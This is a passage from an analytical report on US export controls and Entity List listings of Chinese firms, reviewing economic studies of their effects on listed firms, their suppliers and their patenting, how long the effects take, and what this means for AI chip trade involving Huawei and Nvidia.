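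BIS warned that it may still punish foreign companies involved in evading the new rule by adding them to the Entity List, and that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Bloomberg reports that Alibaba is relying on its own AI chips to make up for the loss of rented American ones. The company expects growth in its AI revenue to slow next year and recover by 2028.

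## What the statistical studies find across many firms

ZTE, Huawei and SMIC are well known partly because their listings had striking results. Most Chinese firms on the Entity List are obscure, and economists have recently begun to estimate how a listing affects them.

Nearly all of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare how listed firms changed after their listing with how similar unlisted firms changed over the same years, and treat the difference as the effect of the listing. If a listed firm's sales rise from 100 to 110 while similar firms' sales rise from 100 to 140, the estimated effect is a loss of 30, even though the listed firm's sales grew.

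The method assumes that the two groups would have grown at similar rates without the listing. Researchers can check whether they did so before the listing, but BIS does not pick firms at random. If it tends to list firms that are about to win large state contracts, the comparison will understate the harm.

### Listed firms' finances

The broadest study of listed firms' accounts is by Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that serves the US government. They used accounts for 2012 to 2024 from Orbis, a commercial database. Of the 1,227 Entity List entries with an address in China, 660 had some financial data in Orbis and 149 had enough for the analysis. They compared the listed firms with unlisted firms in the same industries, giving more weight to those that had resembled the listed firms beforehand.

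Relative to that group, listed firms' revenue was 35 percent lower in the first year and 82 percent lower by the fifth. Employment was 17 percent lower in the first year and 64 percent lower by the fifth. Profit and the solvency ratio (roughly the share of a firm's assets financed by its owners rather than its lenders) did not change significantly.

These percentages may be too large. The regressions use logarithms of revenue and employment, and the paper does not say whether the results were converted into ordinary percentages. The conversion hardly matters for small changes, but it does for large ones. A coefficient of −0.82 means revenue is multiplied by e^−0.82, or 0.44, a fall of 56 percent. A fall of 82 percent would need a coefficient of −1.71.

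| Outcome | Published fall | Fall if the figure is an unconverted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first year | 35% | 30% |
| Revenue, fifth year | 82% | 56% |
| Revenue, five-year average | 58% | 44% |
| Employment, first year | 17% | 16% |
| Employment, fifth year | 64% | 47% |
| Total assets, five-year average | 36% | 30% |

The revenue figures look more like unconverted coefficients. The average of 58 is almost halfway between 35 and 82, as it would be if the coefficient had grown by equal steps each year. If 35 and 82 were already converted to percentages, equal steps in the coefficient would give an average of about 66. This is only a hint, because the steps may not have been equal. On either reading, the typical firm in the study had lost more than half its revenue after five years, compared with similar firms.

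That is far worse than what happened to Huawei or SMIC, partly because the firms in the sample are much smaller. Before they were listed, they had on average about 640 employees and annual revenue of RMB 700 million. Huawei's revenue in 2018 was about a thousand times larger. Including a single year of Huawei's accounts would have raised the sample's average above RMB 900 million, so either the largest groups are missing or extreme values were capped. A firm of 640 people cannot stockpile on Huawei's scale or expect $7 billion from state investors, as YMTC could.

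The sample is also limited to firms with three years of accounts after listing, so it leaves out all 491 Chinese firms that BIS added in 2023 and 2024. The five-year figures come only from firms listed before 2020.

The same requirement weakens the finding on solvency. A firm that went bankrupt within two years of its listing could not be in the sample, and Orbis cannot distinguish a firm that closed from one that stopped reporting. The authors acknowledge this. The study shows that the surviving firms remained solvent, but not how many firms failed.

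The result for profit has a similar weakness. A loss has no logarithm, so the estimate leaves out years in which a firm lost money, unless the profit figures were adjusted for this.

The harm may also look larger than it was because a business group can move contracts from a listed subsidiary to an unlisted one. The listed company's revenue then falls while the group's total stays the same. Inspur's server subsidiary, for example, went on buying American parts for two years after BIS listed its parent. The authors say they could not track such related companies.

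Why revenue should fall so far is not obvious, since a listing restricts what a firm can buy and not what it can sell. Albertson and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The firm's products get worse without American parts, so it sells fewer of them.
- Customers see the listing as a warning and go elsewhere.
- The firm has the orders but cannot make enough to fill them.

The data cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Firms kept staff on as sales fell, so the number of employees per yuan of sales rose, but this could happen under any of them. Revenue fell in every industry studied, and it fell soonest in electronics and computing, which depend most on American parts.

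### Suppliers that lost and suppliers that gained

Crosignani and colleagues studied the sellers by matching BIS announcements with a database of which firms supply which. They covered the Entity List and two milder BIS lists: the Unverified List, for firms whose use of American goods BIS could not check, and the Military End User List.

The $130 billion loss in American suppliers' market value is based on 250 cases in which BIS restricted a supplier's Chinese customer. It is the average loss per supplier, $857 million, multiplied by the 156 suppliers involved. The results varied widely, and in a quarter of the cases the supplier's shares did at least 2.4 percent better than expected from the market's movement.

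Share prices reflect what investors expect, but the suppliers' later accounts also show weaker results. Over the following three years, their revenue was about 8 percent lower than that of similar exporters and their workforce about 7 percent smaller. They had about 13 percent fewer customers in total and gained no significant number of new ones in the United States, Europe or allied Asian countries. Banks also lent them less and charged them more.

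The database counts business relationships, not units sold. If a supplier with a waiting list sent goods meant for a listed firm to its existing customers instead, the database would record a lost customer and no new one. Suppliers' revenue fell, which shows that most did not make up the loss this way, but some may have done so in tight markets.

Listed firms replaced suppliers more easily than suppliers replaced customers. The listed firms formed 50 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than they otherwise would have. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, but the Chinese share rose by about a third and the American share fell by about a quarter.

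Foreign firms that already supplied the restricted companies gained too. In the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and Canada, these suppliers' revenue rose by 14 to 17 percent relative to similar firms. Across suppliers from all countries outside the United States, the gain was only 3 to 5 percent and barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that firms in allied countries make the closest substitutes for American technology. The figures cover each supplier's total revenue, so they do not show how much of the increase came from the restricted customers.

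Investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit as well. A conference poster, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, reports that after a firm was listed, its Chinese suppliers' shares rose 3.48 percent more than market movements would have predicted, while its American suppliers' shares fell 2.93 percent.

These results are hard to reconcile with Albertson and colleagues' finding that listed firms' revenue collapsed, because firms that replaced suppliers one for one should not have shrunk so much. The replacements may have been worse or smaller, which a count of suppliers does not measure. The two studies also cover different firms, which may explain the difference. Crosignani and colleagues could trace supply links for only 92 restricted Chinese firms, and a company must be fairly prominent for its suppliers to appear in public filings and news reports. Large firms probably found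 substitutes more easily than the small ones in the Orbis sample.

### The rule of 2007 on military uses

One of the most careful studies, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a restriction that named no firms. In June 2007 BIS began requiring a licence for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 categories of goods, but BIS dropped 18 of them after public comments and a review. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported goods in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped ones. Its sample contains about 10,000 firms and runs from 2000 to 2013.

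Controlled imports from the United States fell 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group, and controlled imports from the whole world fell 55.4 percent. The value of imports from other countries did not change significantly, so the firms did not replace American goods by buying more from Europe or Japan. The rule left civilian sales lawful, but exporters often could not tell whether a Chinese buyer had military ties, and many avoided the risk. After the Entity List additions, American suppliers likewise dropped Chinese customers that were on no list.

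The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Many firms imported nothing in some years, and zero has no logarithm, so the study used a similar formula that accepts zeros. With that formula, the estimated percentage depends partly on the units used to count imports. The estimated effect on whether a firm imported at all does not have this problem. Before 2007, 27 percent of the firms in an average year imported a controlled good from the United States, and the rule lowered the chance of doing so by 18 percentage points.

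The lack of substitutes may also be partly due to how BIS chose the goods. One test in its review was whether China could get a product from other countries, so the goods that remained controlled were probably harder to replace than most. A listing, by contrast, covers almost everything a firm buys from America, including goods that several countries sell.

The firms responded by increasing their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent relative to the comparison group. Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 percent and other patents by 41.6 percent, so the firms did more than try to copy what they had lost. The number of applications that Chinese patent examiners later granted also rose. Private firms accounted for most of the response.

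The evidence is stronger for an increase in patents than for one in research spending. When the comparison included only firms with closely matching histories, the increase in patents remained clear, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. When the analysis covered only the firms with data for every year, several results became too imprecise to confirm.

### Does a listing raise or lower patenting?

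Studies of the Entity List disagree about its effect on patenting. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, matches 182 listed Chinese firms to a worldwide patent database. Its main estimates compare each firm listed from 2013 to 2019 with an unlisted firm in the same sector that had a similar patent record. Listed firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than the comparison group, or 14.0 percent fewer when each patent is weighted by how often later patents cited it. A revised draft (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern.

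The fall came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors before their listing. Listed firms without such partners filed more patents than the comparison group. Firms with the largest stocks of earlier patents in their industry also suffered less.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, studied manufacturing and information technology firms from 2015 to 2022 and found no significant change in research spending. They also summarise three earlier studies, by Anwar and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues.

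| Study | Firms and period | Research | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods under the 2007 rule, 2000 to 2013 | Spending up 49% | Up 41% |
| Anwar and colleagues; Shen and colleagues | Listed firms, 1997 to 2021 and 2007 to 2020 | Both find more innovation, measured by research as a share of assets or by patents | See previous column |
| Hu and colleagues | Listed firms, 2013 to 2022 | Share of assets or sales up | Little or no effect |
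| Cao and colleagues | Firms listed from 2013 to 2019 | Not measured | Down 10%, or 14% by quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Listed firms, 2015 to 2022 | No change in spending | Not measured |

Part of the disagreement about research comes from how it is measured. Several studies measure research spending as a share of a firm's assets, and listed firms' assets shrink. If a firm keeps spending 50 on research while its assets fall from 1,000 to 700, the ratio rises from 5 to 7.1 percent without any extra research. Hayakawa and Yang argue that this may explain the increases found in earlier studies. Similarly, Huawei's research spending reached a record share of sales in 2021 because its sales had collapsed.

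Whether a study finds that patents rise or fall after a listing can depend on the mix of firms in its sample. Suppose that after a listing, firms with American research partners file 30 percent fewer patents and firms without them file 10 percent more. If 40 of every 100 firms in a sample have such partners, and all the firms filed the same number of patents before the listing, total patents fall by 6 percent. If only 15 have them, patents rise by 4 percent. Two studies could therefore report opposite effects even if listings affected each kind of firm the same way in both samples.

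How a study counts patents matters too. A firm can file many minor patents, or split one invention into several, so its patent count may rise even if the value of its inventions does not. In the World Bank study, the fall was larger after weighting by citations, which suggests that each remaining patent was worth about 5 percent less. Patents filed abroad are also a poor guide, because a firm that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to protect its inventions in their countries.

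Subsidies could raise the patent counts. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms facing a presumption of denial received more government subsidies after they were listed, while firms whose licences BIS reviewed case by case built up their inventories, as SMIC did with machines and materials. If officials reward companies for filing patents, a heavily subsidised firm may file more of them despite losing access to better technology. The estimate would then measure the combined effect of the American restriction and Beijing's response. A government deciding whether to list a firm needs to know that combined effect, but it may change if the subsidies end.

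### Do controls speed up Chinese technology?

These patent results bear on a dispute over whether the controls work. In 2024 US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that Chinese technology was "years behind" and that the controls were working. In 2025 René Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm, warned that controls force rival suppliers to develop. Liu and colleagues quote both and conclude that controls can unintentionally speed up the innovation they are meant to slow.

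The study gives convincing evidence that firms cut off from American goods filed more patents, but it does not show that they caught up. From 2007 to 2013, the affected firms' sales were on average 3.4 percent lower, and their capital 5.7 percent lower, than expected from the comparison group. The study leaves open whether the patents led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

The goods controlled in 2007 also differ from those at the centre of today's controls. American companies had been selling them to ordinary Chinese manufacturers, so many Chinese engineers had probably handled them. No Chinese company has owned an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, and a firm will find it much harder to replace a machine it has never used.

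Evidence that the controls help China's own suppliers is more consistent across the studies. Liu and colleagues found that domestic makers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patents in those technologies, though from a base of only about 0.02 patents per firm a year. The increase is probably overstated, because they identified the suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule. Those records would include firms that had learned to make the goods by then but not firms that had tried and failed.

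Cao and colleagues found a similar division across whole fields of technology. Patenting rose modestly among Chinese firms in fields that supply knowledge to the listed companies' fields, and fell among those in fields that build on the listed companies' work. The poster also reports more innovation among listed firms' Chinese suppliers and competitors, led by state-owned firms, whereas private firms had led the response to the 2007 rule. One likely reason is that replacing foreign technology had become a much more urgent government goal by the time of the later listings.

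The pattern suggests that controls help Chinese firms that make substitutes and hurt those that need the original goods. Whether China gains on balance depends on how good the substitutes become. Patent counts don't measure that, and none of these studies compares the performance of Chinese and foreign products.

### What nobody has measured

None of these economists has tested whether a listing does more or less harm when the goods are scarce. The method removes any effect that a shortage has equally on listed and unlisted firms, so the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 does not automatically distort the averages. But an average can hide two very different effects. If a listing cut revenue by 40 percent when supplies were plentiful and by 10 percent when they were short, and BIS made half its listings under each condition, a study would report 25 percent, which understates the loss in the first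 case and overstates it in the second.

It is also unclear which effect would be larger, because a shortage hurts a listed firm that has to buy the scarce goods, as Huawei did, and helps one that sells them, as SMIC did. A useful study would have to separate buyers from sellers and tight markets from slack ones.

The problem is worse in estimates that span several years. For a firm listed in 2019, the second and third years after the listing were 2021 and 2022, when chips were short. The five-year estimates of Albertson and colleagues therefore mix the effects of time since the listing with those of market conditions.

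The effect on suppliers would be easier to test. Researchers could take the 250 cases from 2010 to 2022 that Crosignani and colleagues collected and sort them by how long each supplier's customers were waiting for deliveries at the time. If suppliers with full order books lose little, their share prices should have fallen less than those of other suppliers.

Researchers also lack a public record of licences for each firm, so they cannot separate firms that lost their American supplies from firms that kept them. Hayakawa and Yang came closest by comparing the two review policies, but case-by-case review can lead to many approvals or few.

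The studies also compare firms with one another and do not measure the effect on China as a whole. If a listing makes a firm lose 20 in sales to an unlisted Chinese rival, which gains 20, the comparison shows a gap of 40 even though Chinese output has not changed. Albertson and colleagues note that they did not consider such wider effects. Their revenue figures therefore show how much a listing weakens the firm BIS named, and could greatly overstate how much production China loses.

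## How long the effects take

Fujian Jinhua lost its foreign engineers within days of its listing, while Huawei's revenue kept growing for more than a year after its own. Six delays account for most of the difference:

- the time before a measure takes legal effect
- the time officials need to close gaps in the rule
- the time a firm's stock lasts
- the time a plant can run without its suppliers' engineers
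- the time a firm needs to approve a substitute and scale it up
- the time before another government retaliates

Some of these delays last days and others years, so the same measure can look harmless at one date and crushing at another.

### Legal effect and gaps in the rule

A measure can become law at once, but temporary permissions often delay its effect on trade. The Affiliates Rule applied immediately in September 2025, alongside a temporary licence of limited scope, according to the law firm Fenwick. Nexperia counted on a 60-day grace period that would have ended on 28 November, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025), but BIS suspended the rule on 10 November. OFAC repeatedly postponed the deadline for Rusal's customers until it lifted the sanction.

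A suspension also gives firms time to prepare. Crowell & Moring point out that BIS can bring the Affiliates Rule back without further notice. But by the time the current suspension ends in January 2027, the subsidiaries the rule covers will have had 14 months to stock up on American goods lawfully.

Gaps in a rule last much longer than grace periods. Huawei could buy foreign-made chips for 16 months after its listing. BIS listed Inspur's server subsidiary two years after listing Inspur, and the loophole for Chinese DRAM plants stayed open for 26 months. iFlytek had been on the Entity List for seven years when BIS restricted the renting of AI chips. BIS eventually closed all of these gaps, so they don't show how long the others will last.

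### Stocks and servicing

Carmakers had some of the smallest stocks. Nexperia warned them on 9 October 2025, five days after China blocked the company's exports, according to the German industry association VDA (2025). A week later the European association ACEA expected stocks to last "only a few weeks" (European Rubber Journal, *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*). Honda stopped its Mexican plant at the end of October. By 31 October Volkswagen had enough chips for about another week (Techzine, *Nexperia live blog*). By contrast, Huawei's stock of processors probably lasted two or three quarters after its foundries stopped delivering.

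Firms can draw down cash as well as stocks of goods. Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms' cash fell for three years and then recovered slightly, while their buildings and machines showed no significant change. The researchers infer that firms pay their running costs from cash and put off closing plants or dismissing staff for as long as they can.

A plant can lose servicing within days, but the damage depends on what its own staff can do. Jinhua and YMTC both lost their American engineers within days, but only YMTC, which had experienced staff, kept producing.

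### Approving and scaling up a substitute

A buyer can switch fastest when another supplier already makes a suitable part and has some to spare. PC makers needed about six months to approve CXMT's memory. ACEA said it would take "several months" to approve new suppliers of simple car chips and build up their production. Eurometal's *Critical chip shortage worsens, production stoppages expected* reports that ACEA wrote later in the crisis that alternative suppliers would need many months to expand. S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* says that Nexperia's parts are easier to replace than a car's more complex chips, but that no single supplier is likely to offer all of them. A carmaker therefore has to approve several suppliers at once.

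If nobody has spare capacity, someone has to buy machines or build a plant. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that 635 new chip plants built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production. In China, the average was 675 days in the last decade of that period. The figures leave out permits and planning. They also leave out projects that had not reached production by December 2020, so the recent averages are probably too low. An industry speaker quoted by Semiconductor Digest said it takes 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States to get from design and permits to the first wafers, but that one very large plant in Taiwan took about 20 months to build.

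If a Chinese chipmaker starts building a plant on the day it loses a supplier, and construction takes 675 days, production begins after about 22 months. A customer then needs perhaps six months to approve the chips, so the substitute arrives in month 28 at the earliest, and the plant still has to reach full output.

Shortages lengthen this delay because chipmakers all order machines at once. During the last chip shortage, the wait for equipment rose from six months in mid-2021 to more than 18, according to DIGITIMES. SemiMedia (2022), citing Nikkei, reported that the machine makers were themselves short of lenses, valves and microcontrollers. TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (August 2026) reported that the wait for ordinary etching and coating machines had doubled to 12 months, and that some imported power-supply equipment took up to 24. The Chinese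 toolmakers AMEC and Piotech could deliver in about nine and ten months, respectively. A Chinese plant that had already approved their machines could therefore expand sooner than one still waiting for foreign ones.

Nexperia's Chinese arm is a recent example, though most of the evidence comes from the company. Its Dutch parent stopped sending it wafers on 26 October 2025, and the Chinese arm began looking for replacements that quarter, according to Yicai's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). In December it told customers that it had enough Chinese wafers for all of 2026. Yet by March it had made only small batches of one product group on 12-inch wafers. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports that the lack of wafers was still disrupting production in the first half of the year.

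In August 2026 Nexperia's Chinese arm said it had rebuilt its supply chain after 330 days, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). That count starts on 29 September 2025, when the Affiliates Rule took effect. The rebuilding took about 300 days from the day wafer supplies stopped. In November the company was still moving existing products to the new supply chain, though it said it was delivering some parts in 4 to 6 weeks instead of 12 to 16, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026).

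Customers in Europe face a new shortage. CNA's *Chipmakers warn AI demand is creating bottlenecks in automotive supply chain* reports that Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November 2026 that the company was "totally oversubscribed" because some competitors had moved capacity from basic chips to products for AI data centres. A carmaker that wants to replace Nexperia now has fewer alternatives than a year earlier.

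### Retaliation

Governments can retaliate in days because they only have to stop goods at their own border. China blocked Nexperia's exports four days after the Dutch order and announced its rare-earth controls ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. It put 11 American firms on its "unreliable entity list" on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs. Beijing can also suspend such measures quickly. In November 2026 it extended its suspension of the April measures by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

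Retaliation often peaks before the original measure has done much damage. BIS gave up the Affiliates Rule before Nexperia's grace period ended. Huawei's sales, by comparison, started falling about 17 months after its listing. A government that gives way to early pressure may therefore never learn what its measure would have done.

### The cases side by side

A question mark means the date is uncertain, because it rests on press reports or company claims, or because another measure may have caused the effect. Megaspeed is left out because BIS listed it only in November 2026.

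| Case and date of the measure | First visible harm | Lowest point | First adequate substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 supercomputer: listing, February 2015 | 2015, upgrade missed (?) | None clear | June 2018, Chinese accelerator |
| Rusal's customers: sanction, 6 April 2018 | April 2018, prices jump | 19 April 2018, price peak | Not needed, as deliveries continued |
| ZTE: denial order, 15 April 2018 | 9 May 2018 at the latest | April to June 2018 | None before BIS lifted the ban in July |
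| Fujian Jinhua: listing, 30 October 2018 | Within days | Early 2019 (?) | None known |
| Huawei: listing, 16 May 2019 | 2019, sales outside China | Unclear, as later measures overlap | Own app store after about 4 months, adequate only in China (?) |
| Huawei: chip rule, 15 May 2020 | Last quarter of 2020 | 2021 for revenue, 2022 for phones | August 2023 (?) |
| SMIC: listing, 18 December 2020 | Early 2021, idle advanced lines (?) | Early 2021 (?) | Dutch and Japanese machines at once, but none for extreme ultraviolet |
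| YMTC: equipment controls, October 2022, and listing, December 2022 | October 2022 | Early 2023 (?) | Partial by 2025 (?) |
| Carmakers: Chinese ban on Nexperia's exports, 4 October 2025 | End of October 2025 | Early November 2025 (?) | Other suppliers' parts after several months (?) |
| Nexperia's Chinese arm: loss of wafers, 26 October 2025 | Early 2026 (?) | First half of 2026 (?) | August 2026 (?) |

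When Huawei reached its lowest point depends on what one measures. Its accounts show that revenue rose slightly in 2022 while phone sales went on falling. Fortune (2025) wrote instead that revenue declined sharply in both 2021 and 2022.

Whether a substitute is adequate is also a matter of judgement. Huawei had its own 5G processor again in 2023, but low chip yields still held it back. It probably shipped a little over 45 million phones in 2024, according to Fidelity's *After years of survival, China's Huawei returns to revenue peak*, compared with 240 million in 2019, when it still owned Honor.

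### What a stockpile is worth

Suppose a firm loses its only supplier of a part when it holds 12 months of stock. A substitute starts to arrive in month 30 and rises steadily to full supply in month 54. The firm has nothing from month 12 to month 30, which costs it 18 months of supply. Over the next 24 months it gets half of what it needs on average, which costs it another 12. If the stock runs out before the substitute starts, the loss is:

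months with no supply + half the months of ramp-up = 18 + 12 = 30

With 24 months of stock, the firm has no supply for only 6 months and loses a total of 18 months of supply. Each extra month of stock reduces the loss by a month, and each extra month of ramp-up increases it by half a month. If the substitute reached full supply in month 66 instead of 54, the firm with 12 months of stock would lose 36 months of supply instead of 30.

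Advance warning helps more than stock alone because the firm can also start work on the substitute earlier. Suppose the firm learns of the measure a year ahead, doubles its stock to 24 months and brings the whole substitute programme forward by a year. The substitute then starts in month 18 and reaches full supply in month 42. Without stock, the firm would lose 18 months of supply before the substitute starts and another 12 during the ramp-up. The 24 months of stock reduce the total loss from 30 months to 6.

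Advance warning of the ban helps the firm less when supplies are short. To add 12 months of stock in a year, the firm has to buy twice its usual amount. If suppliers sell it only half the extra goods, it enters the ban with 18 months of stock instead of 24 and loses 12 months of supply instead of 6. It may also have to wait longer for the machines that make the substitute.

A firm can also ration its stock. If a substitute will be available in month 30, a firm with 12 months of stock can last until then by using 40 percent of the normal amount each month. It still loses 18 months of normal supply, but it never has to stop completely. Huawei did something similar when it sold Honor and kept its remaining chips for its more expensive phones.

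### When to judge a listing

The firm in the first example, with 12 months of stock and no warning, gets the following share of its normal supply:

- first year: 100 percent
- second year: none
- third year: about 6 percent
- fourth year: 50 percent
- fifth year: about 94 percent

An assessment after one year would conclude that the controls had not hurt the firm, although it had kept going only by using up its stock. After three years the firm would seem unable to recover, although a working substitute had been arriving for six months. If the firm had rationed its stock from the start, its supply would have dropped by 60 percent at once, and the first-year assessment would have concluded that the controls had hurt it, although the total loss would have been almost the same.

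Early judgments of export controls can be wrong in either direction. A year after Huawei's listing, its strong 2019 results could easily have been mistaken for proof that the listing had failed. Near YMTC's low point, TrendForce forecast that the company might leave its market by 2024, treating a temporary loss of suppliers as permanent.

Deliveries, inventories and the share of needs that a substitute covers are better early indicators of a control's effect than revenue. Huawei's inventories grew in 2019, for example, a sign that its sales did not yet reflect the loss of suppliers. Companies often announce substitutes before they can supply them in quantity, as Nexperia's Chinese arm did, so counting parts delivered is safer than counting products launched.

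A firm that regains full supply may only have matched the technology it could buy before the controls. Huawei's 2023 processor was still less advanced than that, and its competitors had moved further ahead in the three years since TSMC's last delivery. Years of lost supply also leave a firm with less money for research and fewer customers, and it does not recover either as soon as the substitute reaches full output. A fair assessment of technological delay therefore has to compare the firm with its competitors at the time as well as with its own past.

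## What carries over to AI compute hardware

When BIS listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, unlisted Chinese rivals could still buy most of the same goods. But BIS has controlled the leading AI chips by performance and destination since October 2022, so a seller now needs a licence even if the Chinese buyer is not listed.

### What a listing still adds

Listing a firm mainly affects its access to goods below the limits of the chip rule. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The card is weaker than Nvidia's AI processors and complies with the export rules, so Nvidia can sell it to companies that BIS has not listed. Inspur's server subsidiary, whose entry carries Footnote 4, could lawfully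 buy the card only if the seller had a licence.

The same difference applies to memory. In December 2024, BIS tightened its controls on HBM bound for any buyer in China, but ordinary DRAM has no comparable control. An unlisted Chinese chip designer can generally buy low-power DRAM, the kind used in phones, from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei cannot, because the 2020 chip rule attached to its entry covers all foreign-made chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that half of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use low-power DRAM instead of HBM. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could supply that memory, because by early 2026 CXMT was making enough for hundreds of thousands of such chips.

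### Sellers with waiting lists

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a limit on how fast AI companies can add computing power. New factories take years to build, so buyers compete for every chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also in short supply. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to use 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026, yet reports that even Nvidia is reducing the memory planned for its next flagship chip.

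Nvidia's position is therefore close to that of the supplier with 120 orders for 100 units. In November 2026, BIS restricted chip sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies then forecast that Nvidia might lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue the next year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said total revenue would not suffer because the company had a backlog of orders. Kress had reason to reassure investors, but both forecasts could be right if Jefferies counted the orders Nvidia would have to refuse and Kress assumed other customers would take the chips.

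The refusals would start to cost Nvidia money once supply caught up with demand. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports that SMIC's Zhao Haijun expects a severe capacity crunch in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028. He thinks the supply of memory for AI may then match demand while processors remain in short supply.

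### What the H200 licences show

The H200 calculates as fast as Nvidia's H100 of 2022 but has more memory. It is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. BIS followed in January 2026 with a rule that replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

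- The exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- Buyers must screen their own customers and follow other compliance procedures.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Eligible chips that pass through the United States on their way to China pay a 25 percent tariff.

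Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had licences by July, but H200 deliveries were still negligible. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November a House committee said Washington had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by CFR.

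In November, about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong because China had not approved large imports, two people told Reuters, though several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but she did not explain why.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would cost $6 billion even at $10,000 each, well below the normal price of an H200. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters or not at all, or the stock may be smaller than Reuters' sources believed.

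As with SMIC's $41 billion of approvals, the licences cap trade but are a poor guide to deliveries. SMIC's suppliers needed only American approval, whereas H200 sales also need approval from Beijing, which gave it sparingly to protect demand for Chinese processors.

The stranded chips are also an exception to the rule that refused goods go to another buyer. Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, and each of Nvidia's newer B300s carries 288. The memory in 600,000 H200s would have been enough for about 294,000 B300s, which would calculate about 1.7 times as fast in total as the H200s. Nvidia could have made the B300s for customers on its waiting list, but memory already built into an H200 cannot go into another chip.

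### How many chips China makes

Most outside estimates put Huawei's output of AI computing power in 2026 at between 1 and 4 percent of Nvidia's or of American output. They count different things:

| Who made the estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100s | Under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of its range |
| Epoch AI, counting only chips with Chinese HBM | About 240,000 chips | About 0.5% of Nvidia's |
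| CFR, on deliberately generous assumptions | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress | Equal to 62,000 to 160,000 B300s | 1% to 2% of US output |
| Perry World House | 750,000 of its newest chips | Under 1% of US competitors' |

The Institute for Progress figures for Huawei, which the Hudson Institute cites, are lower than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI counts a B300 as about 3.4 H100s, which puts the Institute for Progress range at 210,000 to 550,000 H100s. Their figures for the American side nearly match, at about 23 million H100s. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, counts only Huawei's newest model, which explains much of its lower figure.

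Forecasters have been better at predicting Huawei's share than its volume. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argued for keeping the controls and used a figure of 800,000 Huawei chips for that year, which it described as double the highest public estimates. Chinese figures later gave 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Even with its high figure, CFR calculated that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster.

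Shipment counts for the first half of 2026 broadly fit Epoch AI's estimate. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) cites IDC data showing that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China from January to June, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei would have to ship about 60 percent more in the second half than in the first to reach 1.5 million for the year.

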